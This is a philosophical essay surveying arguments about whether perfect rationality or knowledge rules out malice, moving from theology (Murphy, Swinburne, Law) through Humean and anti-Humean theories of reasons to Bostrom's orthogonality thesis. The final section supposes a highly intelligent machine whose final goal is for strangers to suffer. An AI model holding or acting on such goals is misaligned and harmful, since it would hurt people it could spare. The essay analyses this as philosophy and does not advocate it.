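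If a tap is dripping, we need some reason not to fix it, even though the requiring reason to fix it is weak. A justifying reason can be strong enough to make a great sacrifice rational, yet the agent can still rationally decline to make it. For Murphy's God, the good of creatures is only ever a justifying reason, like the concert. He can rationally end a famine, but unlike Swinburne's God, he can also rationally let it continue for no reason. Murphy therefore thinks that the suffering in the world is no evidence against God's existence.

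Murphy denies that a God like this is capable of malice, even though such a God needs no reason to let people suffer. He claims that God never intends evil, either as an end or as a means. An action succeeds only if what the agent intends comes about, so if God intended a man's pain, the pain would be part of what made God's action succeed. Murphy thinks that such close involvement with evil would be unfitting for an absolutely perfect being, an offence against God's own goodness rather than the man's, and he connects this with God's holiness.

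So Murphy's God cannot be malicious. He would not press the switch to hear the stranger scream, or to draw the guard away from the cash box. But he does not have to be kind. If a faulty wire were about to shock the stranger, he might leave it alone, and he would not need a reason for doing so.

Murphy also allows that God may make use of evils without intending them, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Frances Kamm. In his example, Murphy wants a fifth cup of coffee, knows that it will keep him awake, and plans to use the sleepless hours for administrative work, but he does not drink the coffee in order to lie awake. Natural selection involves the early deaths of countless animals, and Murphy says that God likewise made use of these deaths in bringing about rational creatures but did not intend them. Swinburne objects that an all-powerful being could have produced rational creatures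 in some other way.

Murphy and Swinburne argue about this with an example that recalls Hume's gouty toes. A man crosses a room to get coffee. Several routes are equally easy, but he knowingly takes one that involves stepping on someone's foot. Murphy accepts that the man probably meant to do it, because he had a requiring reason to go another way and must have been after something when he ignored it. But we cannot draw the same conclusion about a being that had no requiring reason to avoid the foot. Swinburne replies that anyone who could get what he wants harmlessly, and chooses the harmful way, intends the harm as a means. That seems too quick. If we imagine the foot removed and everything else unchanged, the man may be just as happy with his coffee. In that case he did not want the pain even as a means, and was indifferent to it rather than malicious.

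Swinburne also defends the view that God has obligations like ours. He thinks the same very general principles apply to God and to humans, but demand more of God because he has more power and is more fully responsible for his creatures. God is nearly the whole cause of their existence, while parents are only a small part of the cause of their children's. Swinburne also says that "morally good" gets its meaning partly from examples, one of which is promoting the well-being of others. It would therefore be a contradiction to call a being morally good and deny that it cares about anyone's welfare.

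Even if this is right about the word, a being could admit that it was not morally good and ask what reason it had to be. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfect Goodness* (2013), Murphy points out that a perfect frog has webbed toes, but an absolutely perfect being need not have toes. Some perfections, such as knowledge, are good for anything to have, while others, such as webbed toes, are good only for a particular kind of creature. He thinks it is an open question which group moral goodness is closer to.

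Murphy's argument against malice does not extend to rational agents in general. He rules out malice in God because God is perfect, but the agent at the switch is only rational and well informed. It has no holiness that would make wanting the stranger's pain unfitting. Murphy's doubts about requiring reasons do apply rather well to the agent, since it does not depend on the stranger, may have no sympathy for him, and may not be human. The Kantian explanation could still cover it, because it is one agent among others, but only if Kantians can repair the step from "my pain gives me a reason" to "your pain gives me a reason". If they cannot, the agent may have only a justifying reason to leave the stranger alone, and it lacks the perfection that keeps Murphy's God from wanting to hurt him.

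### Could there be an evil god?

In "The Evil-God Challenge" (2010), the philosopher Stephen Law asks believers to consider a god who is all-powerful, all-knowing and as evil as can be. This god wants creatures to suffer, and foresees everything if anyone can. Most people think such a god obviously doesn't exist, because the world contains too much laughter and beauty, but Law shows how a believer in the evil god could explain these away. Defenders of a good god often say that he allows cruelty because he wants people to have free will. The evil god's defender can say that he allows kindness for the same reason, since only free people can be truly wicked. The defender can add that the evil god gives us children so that we will worry about them, and healthy bodies so that we can watch them decline. Law does not believe in the evil god, but he asks why anyone should think a good god is much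 more likely.

A believer might answer that the evil god is impossible. Law thinks the challenge would remain, because people reject the evil god on the evidence of the good in the world, without needing proof that he is impossible, and they could likewise reject a good god on the evidence of suffering. But the question about malice depends on whether an evil god is possible.

Christopher Weaver argued in 2015 that moral rationalism makes an evil god impossible. In outline, his argument is that if morality forbids tormenting people, then the evil god has decisive reason not to torment them, and knows this because he is all-knowing. If a rational being is always moved by the reasons it recognises, the evil god is moved to stop, and so is not thoroughly evil.

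Someone who believes that an evil god is possible could reply that Law describes his god as all-knowing, not as rational. A person can know they have a reason to do something and still not do it, as when they hear the alarm and stay in bed. This reply does not apply to the agent at the switch, which is rational by definition. If "rational" means substantively rational, and morality always provides decisive reasons, then the agent will not press the switch.

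But moral rationalism can also be used in the opposite direction. Weaver infers the reason from the requirement, while Murphy accepts the same principle, finds that God lacks the reason, and infers that there is no requirement. Someone could likewise argue that if the agent at the switch has no decisive reason to spare the stranger, morality does not require it to. Many people would sooner give up moral rationalism than accept that conclusion. We cannot tell from the principle alone which way to argue, because we would already have to know whether the agent has the reason.

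According to Mawson (2002), in *Omnipotence and necessary moral perfection are compatible*, Wes Morriston argues from omnipotence that an all-powerful being should be able to bring about any state of affairs that one can consistently describe. The malicious torture of an innocent child is one such state of affairs, so an all-powerful being could bring it about, whereas a being that is good by necessity could not. Morriston concludes that God might be all-powerful and in fact good, but not all-powerful and incapable of evil.

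Morriston imagines a being called D, who resembles God except in his morals. D has no difficulty bringing himself to torture children, but he cannot bring himself to cause a sunset, a symphony or a baby's smile unless he knows that some greater evil requires it. Most people would say that D is not all-powerful because of this inability. Morriston asks why they should say anything different about a God who cannot bring himself to do evil.

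Mawson answers that being able to choose evil is not really a power. Aquinas had said that to sin is to fall short of a perfect action, so being able to sin is a weakness. Morriston explains that, on Aquinas's view, this weakness comes from ignorance or a weak will. Mawson thinks that these two faults do not cover every case. He imagines Mr A, who wants to leave his wife for Ms B but would lose half of the couple's property in a divorce. Mrs A cannot swim, so Mr A takes her out on their yacht, pushes her overboard, reports an accident and lives happily with Ms B on the insurance money. He knows that the murder is wrong, and he is not overcome by passion. He counts its wrongness as a reason against it but decides that his own happiness matters more.

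So Mawson adds a third fault, being unreasonable about how much moral reasons weigh. He thinks if God exists, Mr A has made a mistake of this kind, because his lasting happiness depends on a relationship with God that the murder is bound to damage. This is the prudential argument again, with God in place of Hobbes's allies. God has none of the three faults. He is not ignorant or weak, and since he can do anything, he never has to do wrong to get something worth having.

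This is a very good argument against instrumental harm. An all-powerful thief could empty the cash box without waking anybody, and an all-powerful Mr A could have Ms B and the money while his wife sailed happily round the world. Perfect foresight helps much less, since the thief might foresee that only a scream would move the guard. But power does not rule out malice in the same way. If Mr A wants his wife to drown, no amount of power will satisfy that desire unless she drowns. Mawson would say that God always has more reason not to torture a child than to do it, and he takes himself and Morriston to agree that moral reasons are genuine reasons. D could agree too, and still think that the child's agony mattered more to him. To call D unreasonable, one needs the premise that moral reasons outweigh desires like his, and that premise does not follow from D's knowledge and power.

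### Feeling what the victim feels

The arguments so far rely on the all-knowing being's knowledge of what is good. Knowing how pain feels might be enough to rule out malice without that knowledge. A judge who has been in prison may pass shorter sentences than one who has only read about it, even though nobody has corrected his moral principles. Similarly, an agent that knew exactly how the stranger's pain felt to him might no longer be able to want him to suffer.

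Zagzebski thinks that omniscience includes a complete grasp of every creature's experience. She starts from Frank Jackson's example of Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour. When Mary leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. A being that knows everything must know that too. A woman who empathises with a grieving friend has something like a copy of his grief, but she remains aware that the grief is his. In Zagzebski's view, God would similarly have a perfect copy of every experience while remaining aware of whose it is.

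God would therefore have a perfect copy of the torturer's delight as well as of the victim's pain, which some people find shocking. Zagzebski replies that one can grasp a feeling by empathy without adopting or approving of it, so God can know what it is like to enjoy cruelty without enjoying it. That is reasonable, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes that knowing how suffering feels will end malice. If God can grasp the torturer's delight perfectly and still be disgusted by it, it seems that a torturer could grasp the victim's pain perfectly and still enjoy inflicting it.

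Swinburne doubts that a being has to feel pain, or even be able to feel it, in order to know what it is like. He imagines scientists making an exact copy of him in a laboratory. The copy has never seen anything, but he knows what colour is because his brain is just like Swinburne's. Swinburne thinks the copy would know this even if the scientists had made him blind, since he would recognise colours if he could see them. If knowledge of pain can be like that, a being could know everything about what pain is like without ever feeling it.

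David Pearce makes a much bolder claim in the comments of a web forum. He holds that nobody can act rationally without representing the world accurately, and that nearly everyone represents it badly, because evolution has given each of us the illusion of being at the centre of the universe. Our own experiences therefore seem more real and more important than anyone else's. His example is Jane, who wants a burger. The cow has a much stronger preference not to have its throat cut, but only Jane's own desire is vivid to her. Pearce compares this with an evening when Jane keeps drinking with her friends, even though her desire tomorrow not to have a hangover will be much stronger. In both cases, he says, she gives in to the weaker preference because it is nearer. In his view, an ideally rational agent would weigh every point of view impartially and satisfy the stronger preference.

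Pearce's argument extends Socrates' art of measurement from one's own future to other minds. The obvious objection is that Jane will feel tomorrow's headache herself but will not feel the cow's throat being cut. Pearce suspects that a person does not last from one day to the next in the way we suppose, so that tomorrow's Jane is more like a successor with the same name. If Jane should care about that successor, then by the same reasoning she should care about the cow. But Jane could as easily conclude that she need not care about either. Pearce replies that the contents of a single moment would be a terribly poor basis for a theory of rational choice. He may be right, but an agent that cared only about the present moment would not be wrong about what anyone felt.
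Moving from "the cow's preference is as real as mine" to "I must give it equal weight" requires the same step that caused Nagel so much difficulty.

Impartial weighing would not always protect the victim either. If ten thousand people in an arena each badly want to see a man whipped, satisfying the stronger preference might mean whipping him. The impartial agent would not be malicious, because it would be hurting him only as a means to their enjoyment. Pearce thinks a future superintelligence will most likely consist of our own biological descendants after they have re-edited themselves. He doubts that it would wilfully make us suffer, but he admits that it might convert us into matter optimised for bliss.

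Pearce also argues that a sadist who enjoys a victim's panic has misrepresented it, because there is nothing enjoyable about panic. The sadist's brain releases its own opioids, which affect how he imagines what the victim is going through. Pearce compares him to a person whose brain is stimulated with electrodes so that everything seems funny, even his own child drowning. A psychopath may know that his victims suffer and predict their behaviour better than they can, but he still does not represent their suffering as they feel it.

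This is surely true of some sadists, who may have only a hazy idea of what they are doing. But Pearce doesn't distinguish what a person is thinking about from how he feels about it. A goalkeeper who sees the other team's best player miss a penalty may be overjoyed while knowing exactly how wretched the player feels, because he once missed one himself. If he found out that the player had bet on his own team to lose and was thrilled, he would be less pleased. A sadist can likewise take pleasure in the fact that his victim's panic is unbearable, and to do that he has to represent it as unbearable. If he wanted to cause suffering but mistook the panic for fun, he would have no reason to cause it.

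Pearce thinks that a sadist could not go on hurting people if he felt their sensations as though they were his own. The few people with mirror-touch synaesthesia come close to this, because seeing someone else touched produces a feeling of touch in their own bodies. If the sadist had a perfect version of the condition, Pearce says, hurting someone would be like hurting himself. He would very likely stop, but he might only do so because it hurt him, which would be prudence. We could test this by offering him a drug that removed his copy of the pain and left the victim's unchanged. If he took it and started hurting people again, he had never stopped wanting the victim to suffer. He might even continue without the drug, since people will put up with a good deal of pain for something they want badly enough.

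It is also odd to call such a copy accurate, because a sadist who feels the victim's pain as his own has a false belief about whose pain it is. If he corrects the belief, he is in the position of Zagzebski's empathiser, who grasps the pain fully and knows that it belongs to someone else. Pearce doubts that anyone can understand extreme distress and be indifferent to it, because being disturbing is part of what distress is. But it is disturbing to the person who has it, and the sadist isn't indifferent to it anyway. Suppose that a man's captors held his head under water day after day, and that years later he has prisoners of his own. He could beat or starve them, but he holds their heads under water because he remembers how it felt to be sure that his next breath would be water.

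## Reason sets no ends: Hume and the coherent sadist

The man who holds his prisoners' heads under water knows what will happen to them and how it will feel. Most people would say something is badly wrong with him. Humeans agree that his desires are terrible, but they think he satisfies them effectively and makes no mistake in reasoning.

### What reason can correct

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise*, tries to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. (By "passion" he means any desire or emotion, including the mild ones.) His main argument goes like this:

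1. Reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects.
2. Mathematics moves nobody by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market.
3. Knowing that one thing causes another moves nobody who is indifferent to both.
4. So reasoning directs the motives that people already have, and never produces one alone.
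5. Only a motive can hold back another motive. So reason alone cannot hold back a passion.

Suppose the agent in the railway station discovers that the switch is connected to the bench. If it loves screams, it will walk towards the switch, and if it hates them, it will keep away. If it doesn't care either way, the discovery won't change what it does.

Hume also argues that a passion cannot be false, because it does not represent anything. He says that his anger no more refers to something else than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. This is an exaggeration, since an angry man is usually angry with somebody about something. An example in Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) helps to repair the argument. A man shops with a list while a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. Suppose both lists say "butter" but the basket contains margarine. The detective should correct his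 list, whereas the shopper should change what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and desires are like the shopper's. Someone who wants the stranger to scream, and finds him sleeping peacefully, has not discovered that his desire was false.

Hume allows that people can call a passion unreasonable when it depends on a false belief or when someone chooses means that will not work, but he thinks the fault even then is in the judgement. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop longing for it when he learns that it isn't. If a passion involves neither mistake, Hume thinks it cannot be unreasonable. He concludes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He says the same about choosing his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort, so he is not claiming that selfishness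 is especially rational, though people often quote the first remark as if he were.

Hume thought that people sometimes hurt others as an end in itself. When someone injures him, he says, he often wants that person to suffer "independent of all considerations of pleasure and advantage to myself". He counts resentment, along with benevolence and kindness to children, among our natural instincts. When such feelings are calm, people mistake them for reason, because reasoning does not stir up much emotion either. On this account, a woman who thinks reason forbids her to press the switch may just be feeling a calm kindness, and calm resentment may likewise lead a judge to think reason demands a harsher sentence.

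Hume's position is more extreme than that of most philosophers who now call themselves Humeans. Suppose a man wants a fire, knows that he has to strike a match, and doesn't bother. He has no false beliefs, so it is hard to see how Hume could call him unreasonable. Modern Humeans usually do call him irrational, and their opponents ask what entitles them to. If reason can require us to take the means to our ends, it might also require us to have some ends and not others. A Humean can answer that the man with the match is inconsistent because he fails to do what his own plan requires, while the sadist who presses the switch is following his.

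### Starting from what a person cares about

Bernard Williams defended a less extreme view in his 1979 essay *Internal and external reasons*. He held that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. These motives include loyalties, projects and habits of emotional response as well as desires.

Williams thinks that some desires give a person no reason to act. In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. The man believes he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he is wrong.

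Deliberation can also do more than find means to an end. Someone may work out how to fit two projects into one week, decide which of them matters more, or consider what would make an evening entertaining. He may even lose a desire by imagining what it would be like to satisfy it. A man who wants his brother's shop to fail might picture his brother carrying the sign out to a van and find that he no longer wants this. Williams could say that the man had a reason to leave the shop alone even before he thought about it, because he still had some affection for his brother. If the agent at the switch has no feeling of this kind, there is nothing from which deliberation could produce a reason to avoid harm.

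People often say that others have reasons which do not depend on their motives. Williams takes an example from a story by Henry James, in which Owen Wingrave's family insist that he should join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams calls the family's claim an external reason statement, and argues roughly as follows that all such statements are probably false:

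1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, he must be able to enlist for that reason.
2. He has no motive to enlist, so he would have to acquire one by coming to believe that he has this reason.
3. It is not enough that his family might sweep him away with a moving speech. He must be able to reach the belief by deliberating correctly.
4. But deliberation has to start from motives he already has. If they could lead him there, the reason would be internal after all.

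The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) suggests that, on one reading, Williams goes wrong in assuming that a reason for acting helps explain what someone would do. Perhaps a reason to enlist instead explains why enlisting would be good, in which case it need not depend on Owen's psychology. The entry also reports an objection based on reasons for belief. A husband with overwhelming evidence that his wife is having an affair has reason to believe it, even if he would much rather not. If reasons for belief do not depend on what people want, it seems odd that reasons for action should. A Humean might reply that beliefs aim at the truth, while actions aim at satisfying the agent's desires. That would explain the difference, but an opponent will ask why actions should not also aim at what is good.

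Under Williams's theory, we can still say that a man is cruel or selfish, and that everything would be much nicer if he were not. Williams objects only when critics also call the man irrational, even though nothing in his motives gives him a reason to act differently. He calls this "bluff". He later suggested that blaming someone can sometimes give him the reason that his critics seem to assume he already has. If a bully wants people to respect him and they blame him for bullying, he now has a reason to stop. Blame won't protect the stranger at the station, because nobody will find out what happened to him, and the agent may not care about respect anyway.

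### Three outcomes and one number

Decision theorists have a precise way of making the same point. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, we can assign a number called a utility to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Two of the conditions are completeness and transitivity. The others concern gambles:

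- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there is some gamble between X and Z that it likes exactly as much as Y.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and a cup of tea to a coin toss between Y and a cup of tea.

These conditions don't depend on what X, Y and Z are. For example, suppose an agent can choose among three outcomes, which give it and a stranger different amounts of something they both want. In A, they each get 10. In B, the agent gets 9 and the stranger gets nothing. In C, the agent gets 10 and the stranger gets nothing. Let the agent's utility be its own payoff minus *s* times the stranger's, so *s* measures how much the agent wants the stranger to lose.

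| *s* | A (10, 10) | B (9, 0) | C (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

An agent with *s* = 0 cares only about its own payoff. It rejects B, which would lower its payoff by 1, but it is indifferent between A and C and might toss a coin to decide whether the stranger gets anything. So even an agent with no malice could harm the stranger, with no gain to itself, without breaking any of the conditions.

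If *s* is above 0, the agent likes C best, because there it hurts the stranger without giving up anything. If C is not available, the agent compares A, worth 10 − 10*s*, with B, worth 9. The two are equal when *s* is 0.1. Above that, the agent prefers B, and gives up 1 unit of its own so that the stranger will lose 10. The agent with *s* = −0.2 is kind, and would give up as much as 2 to save the stranger's 10.

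All four agents satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Each ranks outcomes by a single number, so its preferences are complete and transitive, and it values gambles by their averages, which is enough for the other two conditions. For example, the agent with *s* = 0.2 likes B exactly as much as an even chance of C or A, because 9 is halfway between 10 and 8. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a small fee for each trade until it was back where it started with less money. Nobody could exploit the malicious agent this way, because its preferences are transitive.

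The agents also make the same forecast. They all know that B and C would leave the stranger with nothing. Raising an agent's *s* from 0 to 0.2 would change what it wants without changing its forecast.

Broome argues that conditions like these cannot be the whole of rationality. His example is Maurice, who prefers going to Rome to climbing mountains, because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying at home to going to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing mountains to staying at home, because refusing to climb would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular, but Maurice can deny this by saying that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone climbing. If we let people distinguish outcomes however they like, nobody's preferences need be intransitive. Broome concludes that we have to decide which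 differences it is rational to care about.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to rely on coherence alone, but it does not give us a way to exclude malice. A rational agent may surely care about the difference between a stranger in agony and a stranger asleep. To criticise the sadist, we would have to say that he prefers the wrong one.

### Pain on a Tuesday

Derek Parfit tried to show that some preferences are irrational even when they depend on no false belief. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those that will come on a Tuesday. He would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a mild pain next Wednesday. He knows that the operation will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, that he will feel it himself, and that Tuesday is only a name on the calendar.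 When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

Parfit thinks this man is irrational, and most people who hear about him agree. If they are right, Hume was wrong to think that a preference is unreasonable only if it comes with a false judgement. Parfit later defended the more general view that we have a reason to avoid future agony whether or not we care about it now. The website Farnam Street reports that he compared knowing this to knowing that 1 + 1 = 2. He also thought we can have reasons to prevent other people's agony, though not always conclusive ones.

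Parfit's example of the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays does not by itself show that every sadist is irrational. The man seems irrational because he draws an arbitrary line, and we could make the same complaint about a sadist who wanted to hurt only people whose names begin with P. But a sadist who wants everyone else to suffer distinguishes only between himself and others, and many people who think Tuesdays are irrelevant think this difference matters. Another sadist could want everyone to suffer, himself included, and his desires would then be impartial. To show that these last two sadists are irrational, Parfit needs the claim that agony gives everyone a reason to prevent it.

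Sharon Street replied to Parfit in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She thinks we should work out in detail what the man would be like before we decide that he is mistaken. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical blog post, explains that on one interpretation his preferences change at midnight, and he then regrets having chosen the operation. Street points out that on this interpretation the man is in conflict with himself. On Monday he might have to hide the telephone so that he cannot cancel the operation on Tuesday morning. Perhaps he seems irrational to us because of this conflict, which a Humean can also criticise.

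We could instead imagine that he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. Then there is no conflict, but it is no longer clear that he is in agony, since the sensation does not bother him. He would be very strange, but it is harder to say what he has got wrong. Street calls people like this "ideally coherent eccentrics".

The blog post argues for a further interpretation. A difficult case for Street would be a man who screams all through Tuesday, hates every minute of it, and still never thinks that he should have chosen Wednesday. He is not at war with himself in the way that the first man was, and his pain is real. Street could insist that he has merely got what he prefers. Many people will find that hard to accept, and Humeans can hardly say that he has been misdescribed, since they hold that people can prefer anything. (Bostrom uses Parfit's example too, in defending his claim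 about the goals of intelligent machines.)

### A Caligula who makes no mistakes

Allan Gibbard's example is closer to the agent at the switch. He imagines an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. The real Caligula may have been confused or ill, but this one has thought everything through.

Kantians such as Korsgaard think that a coherent Caligula could not exist, because anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity. Moral realists can accept that he is possible and say that it would be wrong for him to torture people. Street also accepts that he is possible. In her view, what people have reason to do depends on the values they start from, so he has conclusive reason to torture people for fun.

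Many philosophers regard this as a good argument against her view. Ronald Dworkin thought we are more certain that torture is always wrong than we could be of any theory that denies it. Street replies, in part, that we should be careful not to rely on how certain sentences sound. "Caligula has good reason to torture people" sounds as though the speaker approves. It is much less shocking to say that his values support torturing people. Saying so does not oblige us to let him do it, because our reasons depend on our own values, which give us excellent reason to lock him up.

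Street also asks why we are so sure that he is the one who is mistaken. Philosophers have imagined people who care most about counting blades of grass or clasping their hands, and who could be just as coherent as we are. If natural selection had given us different values, we would presumably have been equally confident in them. Street thinks that if there are truths about what matters that do not depend on anybody's attitudes, we would have to be extremely lucky to have the right values. Our confidence that we do would be like that of someone who believes she has won the lottery without having heard the result.

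A critic can reply that we know every lottery ticket has the same chance of winning, whereas we have no reason to think every set of values is equally likely to be true. He may say that torture is much more likely to be bad than good. This seems reasonable, but Caligula could say the same thing with "good" and "bad" exchanged, and each would be relying on judgements the other rejects. The critic may not be troubled by that, because we also have to rely on our own judgement when we argue with someone who thinks the moon landings were a hoax.

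### Would everyone end up wanting the same things?

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), looks for a position between Parfit and Williams. Like Williams, he thinks a person's reasons depend on what that person would want after deliberating perfectly. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he is optimistic that all agents would end up with the same desires if they had full information and resolved the conflicts among their desires. Richard Joyce accepts the rest of this account but denies that they would converge, because what people want after deliberating depends on what they wanted before.

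Smith thinks that part of deliberation is trying to make one's desires more systematic. For example, a woman might not want anyone to kick her dog or her neighbour's dog, but never have thought about cats. On reflection, she may find it makes more sense to want nobody to kick any animal. If enough people reflected this way, their desires might well become more alike.

But it is hard to see why Caligula's desires would converge with ours. His are already far more systematic, since a single general desire explains everything he does. By that standard, someone who cares about unrelated things such as their children, justice and early jazz seems to have more reason to change than Caligula does. Smith could answer that desires have to be justifiable as well as systematic, and that Caligula's are not. But Smith would then need an argument that the desire to cause suffering is unjustified, which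 is what the Humeans have been asking for. Even if everyone's desires did converge, it would not follow that they would converge on avoiding harm.

Smith has to be careful in connecting people's reasons with what their perfectly rational selves would do. He discusses Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has just lost and is so angry that he might hit the winner in the face with his racquet if he went to shake hands. A rational version of this player would be calm and would cross the court to shake hands, but the real player had better stay where he is. So we should ask what the rational player would want the real one to do. The agent at the switch is already rational, so we do not need this distinction there. If it still wants to hear the stranger scream after reflecting perfectly on everything it knows, Smith must either accept that it has no decisive reason to stop or say that it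 is not fully rational.

### Dwelling on the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, and irrational if it would not. In this therapy, a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, and the therapist may not praise, scold or argue about values.

Brandt held that many desires come from accidental associations. For example, a man might enjoy hurting people because, when he was a boy, his father took an interest in him only when he had beaten somebody up. If he keeps reminding himself at the right moments that his father is dead and nobody else is impressed, the enjoyment might gradually fade. Similarly, a woman who has disliked bearded men since one bullied her at school might get over it by thinking about the harmless ones she has met since.

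An agent with perfect foresight would not automatically undergo this therapy. It could know that a scream would win it nobody's admiration without ever having dwelt on that fact. Many smokers know the risks of smoking but don't picture a hospital ward each time they light a cigarette. Brandt's test therefore requires more than foresight, and repeated reflection would probably remove some malice that a perfect forecast would leave in place.

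But other malice might survive Brandt's test, or even grow stronger. A man who hurts people because he likes to see them frightened is imagining something he likes whenhe vividly imagines a frightened victim. Exposure can also weaken the feelings that hold people back. A medical student may feel faint at her first operation and calm at her fiftieth. Someone who began with both a wish to cause pain and a horror of it might likewise lose the horror and keep the wish. Brandt could not then call the wish irrational, because the test is his only standard for desires.

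The test also seems to condemn desires that have nothing wrong with them. If a man vividly pictured digestion every time he sat down to eat, he might lose his appetite, but nobody would conclude that wanting dinner was irrational. So even if malice did disappear, we would still have to ask whether it had been irrational or whether the facts had merely put the person off.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

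Bernard Gert's view falls between Parfit's, that some ends are irrational, and the Humean view that none are. Gert thinks it is irrational to harm oneself without an adequate reason. He thinks harming others may be deeply immoral but is not irrational.

In Gert's example, a person who stays in the path of a speeding truck to win a one-dollar bet is irrational, even if he really wants to win it, but a person who jumps in front of the truck to save a child is not, because the benefit to the child is an adequate reason. Gert therefore does not think rational people must be selfish. He also thinks nobody needs a reason to pass up a benefit, such as Anna's free concert, but that going to some trouble to avoid one for no reason is irrational.

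Gert accepts, though he finds it disconcerting, that it is not irrational for vandals to harm people for no reason if they are certain that nobody will catch them. It would therefore not be irrational for the agent to press the switch either, since it would suffer no harm itself and so needs no reason.

Gert's view does count against some malice. Suppose a man burns his own hand in order to hurt a stranger, and gets no pleasure from it. He has harmed himself, and if the stranger's suffering benefits nobody, it cannot give him an adequate reason, so he seems to have acted irrationally. The agent with *s* = 0.2 may be in the same position when it chooses B over A and gives up a unit of its own. If it gets some satisfaction from the stranger's loss, though, it may have an adequate reason. And if it could choose C, it would lose nothing, and Gert would not call it irrational. So on his view,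 malice is irrational only when the malicious person loses something by it, and even then only if they don't enjoy it enough.

Gert's view fits the way many people talk. We tend to call someone crazy if he cuts off his own finger for no reason, and wicked if he cuts off somebody else's. But Gert has to explain why only the first act is irrational. A Humean will ask why it is irrational at all if the person doesn't care about his finger. Parfit would ask why it should matter whose pain it is, if pain gives a person a reason to prevent it regardless of what he wants.

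### What would change anyone's mind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a conflict between three claims, all of which many people find plausible. Applied to the agent at the switch, they are:

- It is wrong for the agent to hurt the stranger for nothing, whatever the agent wants.
- If it is wrong, the agent has a reason not to do it.
- The agent has a reason not to do it only if that would serve some desire it has.

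If leaving the stranger alone would serve none of the agent's desires, at least one of these claims must be false. Philosophers have rejected each of them. Gilbert Harman made moral duties depend on the agent's own motives, while Mackie and Joyce concluded that moral claims are systematically false. In 1972, Philippa Foot denied that wrongness always provides a reason. Parfit rejected the third claim.

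Humeans would have to give up the third claim if someone found a mistake in the coherent sadist's thinking other than his failure to care about other people. The mistake might be a false belief that all such people must share, or a contradiction of the kind Nagel and Gewirth looked for. Another approach would be to show that Humeans cannot criticise even a man who wants a fire but will not strike a match, unless they accept reasons that do not depend on desire. Humeans would then have to explain why there are no such reasons against cruelty. But they could still return to Hume's own position and stop calling the man irrational.

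To change Parfit's mind, someone would have to undermine his confidence that agony matters whether or not anybody cares about it. Street tried to do this by arguing that the Tuesday man seems irrational only because we have not imagined him properly. She would also need to address the case of the man who screams all day and has no regrets. Disagreement could also raise doubts, because Parfit greatly admired Friedrich Nietzsche, who did not believe that suffering is bad in itself. If the badness of suffering is as evident as 1 + 1 = 2, it is puzzling that Nietzsche failed to see it, since he thought about suffering for most of his life and was in pain for much of it.

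## The orthogonality thesis and advanced AI

Parfit and Nietzsche were both extremely intelligent, but they disagreed about suffering. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes the much more general claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its aims could be. Bostrom was thinking of machines that might become far more intelligent than people, but the claim covers any possible agent, including the one at the switch.

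### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he means something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". His examples of goals are odd rather than cruel, such as a machine that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the digits of pi or making as many paperclips as possible. But the thesis applies equally to a machine whose only final goal is for strangers to be in pain.

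The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that could rewrite itself and badly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions don't rule out an intelligent agent that wants the stranger on the bench to be in pain, because that goal takes no more memory than wanting him comfortable and doesn't require the agent to be stupid.

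Hume's view of motivation would support the thesis, because if beliefs alone never motivate anyone, an agent could believe anything without acquiring a new goal. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, and he describes three ways. First, even if believing that it is wrong to hurt the stranger always gives an agent some motivation not to, the agent might love screams enough to do it anyway. Second, even a very intelligent agent might never form that belief, since it could predict everything that would happen at the station without asking what was wrong. Third, a system might be so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires, so a theory about how one produces the other would not apply to it.

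Bostrom deliberately speaks of intelligence rather than rationality, because some philosophers take rationality to require more than skill at prediction and planning. He takes no position on whether Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays is irrational. His argument requires only that the man could be brilliant at planning. He treats moral facts the same way. Perhaps every fully rational agent would grasp them, and perhaps anyone who grasped them would be moved by them, but an agent might lack whatever faculty this takes and still be superb at prediction and planning. Bostrom wants to know what powerful systems would do, and a system can be very powerful without being rational in this fuller sense.

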